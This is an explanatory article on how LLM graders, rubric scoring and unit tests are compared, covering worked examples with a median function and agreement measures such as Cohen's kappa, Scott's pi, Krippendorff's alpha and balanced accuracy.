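# Agreement between LLM judges, rubric scoring and unit tests when evaluating model outputs

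## What are pairwise judging, rubric scoring and unit tests?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce far more output than people can grade, so developers and researchers grade most of it automatically, in three main ways. In pairwise judging, an LLM receives two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. In rubric scoring, an LLM checks a single output against a list of written criteria, and a formula turns the results into a score. With unit tests, a short program runs the output, which must be code, and checks the result. An LLM that compares or scores another model's outputs is called an LLM grader.

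People use these grades to rank models, decide whether a product is ready for release, and train the next model. But two methods can give the same output opposite grades, so someone has to decide which one to believe.

### One prompt, two outputs

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order or, if the list has an even length, the average of the two middle values. One model returns output A, which is correct and completely bare:

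```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Another model returns output B, together with a clear paragraph on how the function works:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median (middle value) of a list of numbers.

    Raises ValueError if the list is empty.
    """
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("an empty list has no median")
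    ordered = sorted(values)            # put the numbers in order
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]   # take the one in the middle
```

Output B always takes a single middle element, so it gives wrong results for lists of even length, which Output A handles correctly. But on an empty list, A crashes with an obscure indexing error, while B raises an error with a message that describes the problem.

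### Unit tests

A unit test runs a function on a set input and compares the result with the expected value. For example, *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) includes a test for a function that computes the median, which must return 2.5 for the list 1, 3, 2, 5. The documentation of Python's *statistics* module gives two more cases.

| Input list | Expected | Output A returns | Output B returns |
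|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2, 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An output normally has to pass every test, so A passes and B fails. The result doesn't reflect how close B came to passing or how well it is explained. It also doesn't reflect A's crash on an empty list, because none of these tests uses one. Tests cover only the inputs their writer thought of, and some tests are themselves faulty.

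Software engineers have tested the parts of programs separately since the 1950s. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made this a standard way of grading language models. It introduced HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Until then, researchers had mostly compared the text of a model's code with the text of a reference solution. That works badly because two programs can share hardly a line and still compute the same thing. The team found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than right ones. They argued for grading code by functional correctness, meaning whether it passes its tests, which is how human developers already judge code. Because model-written code can do damage when it runs, they ran it in a sandbox, sealed off from the host machine and the network.

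### Rubric scoring

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and exam answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the idea moved to language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric lists statements that are each true or false of the output. The survey treats holistic rubrics as a forerunner of rubric-based evaluation because they don't set out separate criteria.

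Most rubrics relevant to comparisons with other methods are atomic. The LLM grader receives the prompt, the output and one criterion, and returns 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a practical reason for this format: people can label yes/no criteria reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and much subjective calibration. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, evaluates each criterion in a separate model call to keep a good impression on one criterion from affecting the verdict on another.

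A formula then combines the verdicts. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give each criterion a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice-to-have) and compute

**S = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ**

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its verdict, 1 or 0. The score S is the share of the available weight that the output has earned, so it runs from 0 to 1. For the median function, a reasonable rubric on this scale might look as follows.

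| Criterion | Weight | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the correct median | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how the function works | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Documents the function | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Handles an empty list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score S** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **5/8 = 0.625** |

The rubric ranks B above A, the reverse of the test result, even though every verdict in the table is right. Correctness has the largest weight, but the weights of the other three criteria add up to 5, so A would rank first only if correctness had a weight above 5.

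These weights are fairly typical. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that factual correctness must outweigh style, and it gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. On that scale A would score 0.37 and B 0.63, almost exactly as before. B still scores higher because the other criteria together outweigh correctness, even though correctness has the largest single weight.

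Other ways of combining the verdicts give different results. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an output passes only if it meets every criterion, so A and B both fail. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for faults. A penalty of 3 for returning a wrong value would cut B's score to 2/8, or 0.25, and leave A ahead. Gunjal and colleagues also try giving the LLM grader the whole rubric and having it assign one overall score, but then the exact weight it gave each criterion is unknown.

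All these figures assume that the LLM grader spots B's mistake by reading the code. If it misses the mistake, B scores a perfect 1.0. The wording of a criterion can also cause errors. For example, it may be unclear whether a function that crashes on an empty list "handles" it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that rubrics are texts, and that ambiguity in them affects the models developers train on them.

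### Pairwise judging

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made pairwise comparison a scientific method in 1927. The version that uses a language model as judge comes mainly from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's pairwise judge receives the user's question, the two outputs, and an instruction to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict that the first output is better, the second is better, or they tie.

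The judge is also instructed not to favour an output for its position or length, but this is not enough to remove position bias, the tendency to favour whichever output comes first (or second). Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same output won both times. They treated a split result as a tie.

A pairwise judge could choose either answer on the median function. If it works through a list of four numbers, it will find B's mistake and should choose A. If it assumes B's code is correct, it may prefer B for its better documentation, error handling and explanation, because the instruction mentions depth and level of detail alongside accuracy without ranking them. Being able to write a correct median function, as all of today's models can, doesn't help a judge much. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then the strongest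 judge they had, could misjudge answers to an elementary arithmetic problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. One of their remedies was to include a reference solution in the judge's prompt.

A preference also doesn't measure absolute quality, since a judge can prefer A whether both outputs are excellent or both are broken. The number of pairs grows quickly too, from 45 per prompt for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. However, a direct comparison may reveal small differences that separate scores would miss. Zheng and colleagues also expected preferences to change less than absolute scores when the judge model changes.

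### What the methods are for, and where they apply

All three methods appear in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. SWE-bench Verified takes reported problems from public Python projects and uses tests to check the fixes. A fix passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, uses human and LLM preferences to judge answers to 80 conversational questions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses rubrics for programming work, including answering questions about existing code and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

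Product teams often combine these methods. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, describes coding agents as usually evaluated with unit tests for correctness and an LLM rubric for code quality. A team can require an output to pass both, or add up the results and require a minimum total. If both are required, output B fails however well it reads, and output A might fail too.

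The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Tests give a reward of 1 or 0. Developers can use pairwise preferences to train a separate reward model, which then scores new outputs. A rubric score can serve as the reward directly, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that a test-based reward is formally a rubric with one criterion, which a program checks. In training, the choice of method affects what the model learns to produce, not only how it ranks on a leaderboard. A developer who trained a model on the median rubric above would reward B's kind of output more than A's.

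Many tasks can't be graded with all three methods. Unit tests need an output that a program can run and a result that someone can specify in advance, so they can't grade a poem. Anthropic notes that what makes a research report "comprehensive" depends on whether the reader wants a market overview or a scientific review, and that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive. Only LLMs or people can grade such outputs. Other tasks need both a program and a rubric. When an AI agent handles a customer's refund, a program can check whether the database records the payment, but grading the tone of the conversation takes a rubric. Tests can be impractical even for code. Raghavendra and colleagues grade code without running it, partly because each project needs its own working environment, which is hard to set up at scale.

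Pairwise judging needs two outputs for the same prompt, so it can't evaluate a single reply to a customer until there is a second reply to compare it with. Rubric scoring needs suitable criteria, and a general-purpose list isn't always enough. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with one fixed set of criteria for every prompt, it did worse than a model trained with criteria written for each prompt, because the general criteria missed what particular prompts required. Code suits all three methods unusually well because unit tests can run it and people also have to read it, which makes it the natural place to compare them.

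### Reliability, validity and two kinds of agreement

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. Random error makes a grader unreliable, so that it gives different verdicts on the same item, while systematic error makes it invalid, so that it measures something other than the intended quality. Test-retest reliability is how often a grader repeats its own verdict, and a high figure does not show that its verdicts are valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a pairwise judge that always chooses the output in first position, which would repeat itself perfectly even though its verdicts would be worthless.

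Validity therefore has to be tested separately. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality alone, and change after a small edit that alters it. For the median function, renaming a variable in output A should not affect a verdict on correctness, but changing one index so that even-length lists come out wrong should. The seven LLM graders in their study scored 0.945 on the first condition but only 0.319 on the second, so testing only the first would have made them look very good.

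Unit tests can also be consistent without being valid for a given purpose. They usually give the same result every time they run on the same code. The three tests above are a valid, though limited, check of whether a function returns the right median, but they don't measure whether a beginner could understand it.

"Agreement" is ambiguous too. It can mean that two graders give the same verdict, or that a grader matches a reference label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. *SWE Atlas* reports both, comparing three LLM graders with one another on the same responses and comparing the LLM graders with humans on 200 criterion-level verdicts. It measures both kinds of agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance.

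Agreement between two graders and each grader's agreement with a reference label need to be measured separately. Suppose two graders each match a pass/fail reference label on 80% of items. They agree with each other on 100% of items if they make their mistakes on the same ones, but on only 60% if their mistakes never overlap. Two LLM graders may therefore agree closely just because both overlook the same bug.

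A grader's agreement with reference labels is only as informative as the labels. In MT-Bench the labels record which output human experts preferred, while in JudgeBench, another benchmark for LLM graders, they record which output is objectively correct. On the median function, a preference label might favour B while a correctness label would have to favour A, so no grader could match both. Human labels can also come from a different task from the one the LLM grader performs. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of human-graded summaries. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM graders with those ratings, but showed the graders one or two summaries at a time and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study did not define the quality the graders were supposed to rate.

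## What does Cohen's kappa measure, and when does it mislead?

Two graders can agree often without looking at the outputs. If each marks 90% of them "met" at random, their verdicts match 82% of the time, since both say "met" on 81% and both say "not met" on 1%. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict.

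### From counts to kappa

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through two cases. In each, a human and an LLM grader decide whether the same 100 outputs meet a criterion. The first case has these counts:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: not met | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

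The two agree on 40 + 30 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.70. For chance agreement, only the totals matter. The human says "met" half the time and the grader 60% of the time. If they judged independently, both would say "met" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the outputs and both would say "not met" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which makes 0.50 in all. Then

**κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40**

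The grader's agreement was 70%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It therefore gained 20 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

In the second case, the human and the grader both say "met" on 5 outputs, the human alone says it on another 5, and both say "not met" on the remaining 90. Observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is 0.09/0.14, or 0.64. The grader missed half of the outputs that the human marked "met", which isn't apparent from the 95% agreement. The best reason to report kappa is that it exposes graders that give the same answer every time. A grader that always answered "not met" would agree with the human on 90% of these outputs but have a kappa of 0.

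### When one label dominates

Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance. That ratio is 30/50 in the first case and 5/14 in the second. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance produces few disagreements, so each observed disagreement lowers kappa more. One extra disagreement lowers it by about 0.02 in the first case and about 0.07 in the second.

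*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* isolates this effect with data on 60 eyes, each rated "yes" or "no". The examiners agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but 52 of those 53 matches were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. Changing the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", while keeping the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many consider it a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the objection that two graders may both say "met" almost every time because they correctly see that almost every output meets the criterion, yet kappa treats that agreement as chance. Kappa's correction for chance also assumes that graders always guess, which is a poor model of how anyone grades. Still, a sample with hardly any failures provides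 hardly any evidence of whether the graders can recognise one, so neither a low kappa nor high agreement on such a sample shows how well they do it.

Some studies use coefficients that are less affected by label imbalance. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) replaces kappa with Gwet's AC1, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces it with AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). Both coefficients keep kappa's formula but change the chance term. PABAK fixes it at 0.5 for a yes/no verdict. AC1 sets it to 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of "met" verdicts across both graders, so it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. In Rao and Callison-Burch's second case, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.94.

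However, these coefficients give high scores to the grader that always answers "not met". On the same outputs, it gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, but a kappa of 0. They avoid the paradox but lose kappa's main benefit, which is that it gives no credit to a grader that always gives the same answer. It is safer to report raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. High agreement with a low kappa then suggests imbalanced labels, while low values of both suggest that the graders really do differ.

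### Strict graders, lenient graders

Kappa is also lower when two graders have different pass rates, meaning different shares of "met" verdicts. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no verdicts, makes this visible. Call the four counts a (both say "met"), b (only the human does), c (only the grader does) and d (neither does). Then

**φ = (ad − bc) / √(PQ)** and **κ = 2(ad − bc) / (P + Q)**

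where P = (a + b)(b + d) and Q = (a + c)(c + d). The sum P + Q is never smaller than 2√(PQ), and the two are equal only when P = Q, which happens when the pass rates match. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than phi, and a gap between them means that the pass rates differ.

Kappa and phi are close in the two worked cases, at 0.40 and 0.41 in the first and 0.64 and 0.69 in the second. They differ more if a human marks 50 of 100 outputs as "met" and a strict grader marks only 20, all of them among the human's 50. Observed agreement is again 0.70 and kappa is again 0.40, while phi is 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes/no data the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (tau-b) correlations and the Matthews coefficient all equal phi, so reporting several of them adds no information.

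Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, object that kappa doesn't penalise different pass rates enough. Kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, so it takes part of the difference in pass rates as given, although that difference is part of what researchers want to measure. They switched to Scott's pi, which uses the graders' average pass rate instead. For the strict grader above, pi is 0.34. Their LLM graders marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Graders that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score over 10 points away from the human score. When pi was above 0.80, the scores were within about 5 points of each other.

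None of these coefficients shows which way a grader errs. Swapping the 10 and the 20 in the first table turns a lenient grader into a strict one but leaves agreement, kappa and phi unchanged. To see the direction, a reader needs the counts or two rates computed from them. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the grader marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative. In the second worked case, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%.

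The difference matters most when one kind of error is dangerous. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers LLM graders that check whether AI-written medical notes keep an emergency-care instruction. A grader that misses five unsafe notes can have a sensitivity of 90% when unsafe notes are common and 0% when they are rare, even though its agreement is 90% in both cases. The paper also compares a grader that misses all five unsafe notes with one that catches all five and raises five false alarms. In a set of 50 notes, both would agree with the clinicians on 90%. Their kappas would be 0 and 0.62, but a reader who saw only the 0.62 couldn't tell whether the grader's errors were false alarms or missed unsafe notes.

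### Pooling criteria can create agreement

Rubrics add a problem of their own, because a study usually has verdicts on many criteria and wants one figure. Suppose two graders say "met" 90% of the time on criterion A and 10% of the time on criterion B, and that on each criterion their verdicts are completely independent. With 100 outputs, the expected counts are:

| | Both met | Only grader 1 | Only grader 2 | Neither | Observed | Chance | Kappa |
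|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Criterion B | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Observed agreement is the same in every row. Pooling brings the overall pass rate to 50%, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.64. The graders share only the knowledge that A is usually met and B usually isn't, which they could have without reading any outputs. The pooled kappa correctly measures agreement across all the verdicts together, but people tend to read it as evidence that the graders can tell good outputs from bad ones on a given criterion.

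Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish three ways to aggregate: pool all the verdicts and compute one kappa, compute kappa for each criterion and average the results, or turn each output's verdicts into a single pass or fail and compute kappa on those. In their hypothetical rubric, 80% of outputs meet an easy criterion (kappa 0.9) and 5% meet a hard one (kappa 0.2). The average kappa is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, though it comes to 0.89 if both criteria have the same number of verdicts. They recommend reporting all three figures for any rubric with more than a handful of criteria. Averaging is also a problem when the human gives every output the same label on a criterion, because kappa for that criterion is then uninformative or undefined. They advise listing such criteria with their counts instead of dropping them.

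A single overall kappa can hide large differences between criteria or types of task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations…* (2026) compares three LLM graders with human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was between 0.56 and 0.75 depending on the grader, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory design tasks, a second grader agreed with the reported pass/fail outcomes with an overall kappa of 0.76. Kappa was 0.98 on the six tasks that had experimental records and 0.65 on the nine that asked for the construction of a molecule.

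Kappa also varies with the model that produced the outputs. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their *Autorubric* framework on research reports, two LLM graders had a pooled kappa of 0.53, but 0.65 on the clearly weakest system and 0.40 on the top-ranked one. Both graders noticed the same failures in the weak reports. The strong reports were harder to grade, and they matter most to a developer choosing between good models.

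### How uncertain is a kappa?

A kappa from a sample of outputs is an estimate. If n is the number of independent items, pₒ the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement, an approximate 95% interval is

**κ ± 1.96 × √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)**

With 100 items, 85% agreement and chance agreement of 0.5, kappa is 0.70 and the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0357/0.5, or about 0.14, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.84. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Imbalanced labels widen the margin because they raise chance agreement, pₑ, and the margin is divided by 1 − pₑ. In the case with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.64, the margin on 100 items is about 0.3.

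The formula assumes independent verdicts, but verdicts on the criteria of one rubric aren't independent. If a grader misreads an output, it may get four criteria wrong at once, and those four errors carry little more information than one. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recomputes kappa thousands of times, then takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw must take a whole output with all its criteria. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that resampling below the level of the item (here, the output) treats correlated verdicts as independent and makes the interval too narrow.

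In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an LLM grader and trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. The paper's margin of 0.66 percentage points treats every item as independent, but the items come from only 216 sessions. If verdicts within a session were perfectly correlated, the effective sample size would be 216 and the margin about 2.8 points. The true margin lies between these two figures, and estimating it would require resampling by session. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the nose and throat, has 1,013 criterion labels from only 54 responses to six cases, so it resamples whole responses and whole cases. It also repeats the analysis with each case left out in turn.

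### Scores, panels and gaps in the data

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits "met" and "not met" but not scores from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, divides the total observed penalty by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from one. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, so it is 1 for a 4 against a 5 and 16 for a 1 against a 5. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) uses weighted kappa for this reason when comparing LLM graders' scores of investment rationales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) computes a weighted kappa for each criterion before averaging, which also avoids the distortion that pooling criteria can cause.

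Weighted kappa can still mislead when ratings are imbalanced. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal reasoning. On one quality, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet the weighted kappa was −0.11 because almost all the ratings fell in one category.

Fleiss' kappa can be used when three or more graders all judge every item. It averages the share of grader pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance agreement using the overall frequency of each verdict. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.65 for a panel of five LLM graders on clinical rubrics. The panel disagreed most on criteria that an independent expert had already flagged as under-specified, which suggests that the rubric, not the graders, caused some of the disagreement.

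Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is more flexible than kappa because it handles any number of graders, scales from plain categories to numbers, and missing verdicts, which makes it the natural choice when some graders skipped items. On complete yes/no data, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that with 100 items, three graders and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is 0.0013 higher.

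### What to do with "cannot assess"

Many rubric prompts allow a third verdict, "cannot assess", for outputs that don't contain enough information to judge a criterion. A study can drop these items, count them as "not met", or keep them as a separate category. Rao and Callison-Burch apply all three methods to one set of 100 judgments, in which the human and the LLM grader each abstain 20 times.

| Treatment | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
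|---|---|---|---|
| Drop abstentions | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep as a third verdict | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Each row answers a different question. The first is about the items on which both were willing to commit themselves. The second is about an evaluation in which an abstention has the same effect as a failure, and that effect depends on the criterion: it costs the output points if the criterion describes a merit, and spares it a penalty if the criterion describes a fault. The third also asks whether the two agree on what can't be assessed. (Ties between two outputs force a similar choice.)

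Dropping abstentions is the most common source of trouble, because graders don't abstain at random. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, the second grader, Claude Mythos 5.1, declined to grade 63 of 450 attempts under its own safety policy. The reported kappa of 0.76 covers the other 387, and agreement on the 63 is unknown. A study that drops abstentions should give the share of items that remain. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) made "abstain" one of five possible verdicts when it checked its LLM graders against 800 pairs labelled by clinicians. Its main grader reached a kappa of 0.80 (interval 0.73 to 0.87).

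### The trouble with fixed cut-offs

Many papers turn kappa into a word, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against the scale for three reasons. First, how much agreement is enough depends on the use. A heart-rate reading that is good enough for a weekend runner may not be good enough for a patient. Second, researchers also apply the labels to other coefficients, and the same data can fall in a different band depending on the coefficient. Third, the labels don't account for the uncertainty of the estimate.

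The boundaries have nevertheless become working rules. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide, tells product teams to have human experts label 30 to 50 samples and to revise the rubric until the experts' kappa reaches 0.61. If two experts agree on 85% of 40 samples, with chance agreement at 0.5, their kappa is 0.70, give or take 0.22, a range that includes parts of three bands. The guide's final test of the LLM grader uses only 15 to 20 new samples, and even with 20 the margin is about 0.3. The guide also asks for error rates alongside kappa.

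Even with unlimited data, the same grader could pass a fixed kappa threshold on one sample and fail it on another. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs meet the criterion, 0.59 if a tenth do and 0.24 if one in fifty does. Its rating on the Landis-Koch scale falls from "substantial" to "fair" without any change in how it grades.

### The case for balanced accuracy

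Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, conclude that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing an LLM grader. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.90 for the grader just described whatever the mix of outputs. It ranks graders in the same order as Youden's J, a medical testing statistic equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

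Their argument starts from what the grader is for, which is usually to compare models by how often their outputs pass. If a model's true pass rate is x, the grader will measure

**y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)**

Subtracting this expression for one model from the same expression for another gives a measured difference of J times the true difference. If sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.7, J is 0.5. Two models with true pass rates of 60% and 50% then appear to have pass rates of 60% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. A higher J preserves more of the gap. Neither kappa nor plain agreement is as directly related to the measured difference between models.

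The choice of measure can change which grader a team picks. Collot and colleagues describe two graders that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Grader A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. Grader B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher agreement with the reference labels, 90% to 85%, and higher kappa, which works out at 0.42 to 0.38. A has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation is weaker support than the derivation because it didn't include kappa and drew the graders' error rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, which made many of them worse than guessing.

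The derivation assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model it compares, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam questions. On biology, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. On mathematics, the figures were close, at 0.64 and 0.67. When J varies as much as it did on biology, a grader's balanced accuracy on one model is a poor guide to its balanced accuracy on another.

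It also undermines attempts to correct the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation above for x, which gives the true pass rate as (y + specificity − 1)/J. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the two rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the rates from one of them put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler still agrees that graders should be selected by J, but wants it measured separately, with an interval, for each model being compared.

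Balanced accuracy has two further limits that count in kappa's favour. It gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, which may not match how much each kind of error matters. A team that has to review every alarm by hand might prefer grader B. Balanced accuracy also needs a correct reference label, and both human labels and unit tests contain errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's second case, balanced accuracy is 0.75 if the human is the reference and 0.97 if the LLM grader is, while kappa is 0.64 either way. Kappa, reported with the four counts, is the better starting point when two methods disagree and nobody yet knows which to believe, because it treats them alike.

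## How can a preference, a score and a pass/fail result be compared?

Cohen's kappa requires both graders to choose from the same set of verdicts. Pairwise judges, rubrics and unit tests give different kinds of verdict, so researchers have to convert one kind into another before computing kappa. The choice of conversion can change the result substantially. In the example below, the same 100 verdicts give a kappa of 0.76 or 0.25 depending on how ties are handled.

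### From test results to preferences

If only one of two outputs passes its tests, it wins. If both pass or both fail, they tie. On the median function, A passes and B fails, so A wins.

Suppose researchers run unit tests on 100 pairs of outputs, A and B. A wins 25 pairs, B wins 25, and 50 are ties. A pairwise judge that must pick a winner then compares the same pairs. It picks the test winner in 44 of the 50 decided pairs, and it picks A in half of the ties and B in the other half.

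| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: A wins | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Tests: B wins | 3 | 22 | 0 | 25 |
| Tests: tie | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Excluding ties leaves 50 pairs. Observed agreement is 44/50 = 0.88 and chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. With "tie" as a third category, observed agreement falls to 44/100 = 0.44. Chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, so kappa is 0.19/0.75 = 0.25.

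The lower figure is mostly due to the judge's instructions, which don't allow it to return a tie. Under those instructions, even a judge that was right on all 50 decided pairs would reach a kappa of only 0.33. If this judge could return ties, and did so on 40 of the 50 tied pairs with everything else unchanged, kappa would be 0.75.

A third option is to give half credit whenever one method returns a tie and the other a winner. Agreement is then 0.69, and kappa, weighted the same way, is 0.38.

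The figure of 0.76 is the right one for checking whether the judge picks the passing output when only one of two outputs passes the tests. It doesn't show that the judge could replace the tests, because it leaves out half the pairs. The figure of 0.25 covers all the pairs, but it is too harsh because it counts every preference on a tied pair as an error. Outputs that tie on the tests can still differ in readability or in how close they came to passing.

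Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM graders and found that they treat ties in different ways and almost never present the treatment as a deliberate choice. (Norman and colleagues, for instance, leave ties out of their exact-match figures for MT-Bench.)

Dropping the ties that the judge itself returns is riskier, because it tends to remove the harder comparisons. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested LLM graders on pairs of search results. With ties excluded, every grader was right at least 85% of the time and the best reached 93%, but the graders returned more ties as the pairs became harder.

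Tests and preferences can also be combined. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared models on short Python problems. If only one output passed the tests, it won. Otherwise, the winner was decided by LLM judges' preferences, weighted by what a particular kind of user cares about. This is a sensible way to pick a winner, but it can't measure agreement between the methods, because the judges' preferences don't count when only one output passes.

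### From rubric scores to preferences

The output with the higher rubric score wins, usually only if it leads by a set margin. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) treats two scores as a tie if they differ by less than a margin ε. On the median rubric, A scored 0.375 and B scored 0.625, so B wins if ε is 0.2 and the two tie if ε is 0.3. That rubric has a total weight of 8, so its scores move in steps of 0.125 and a margin of 0.05 would have no effect.

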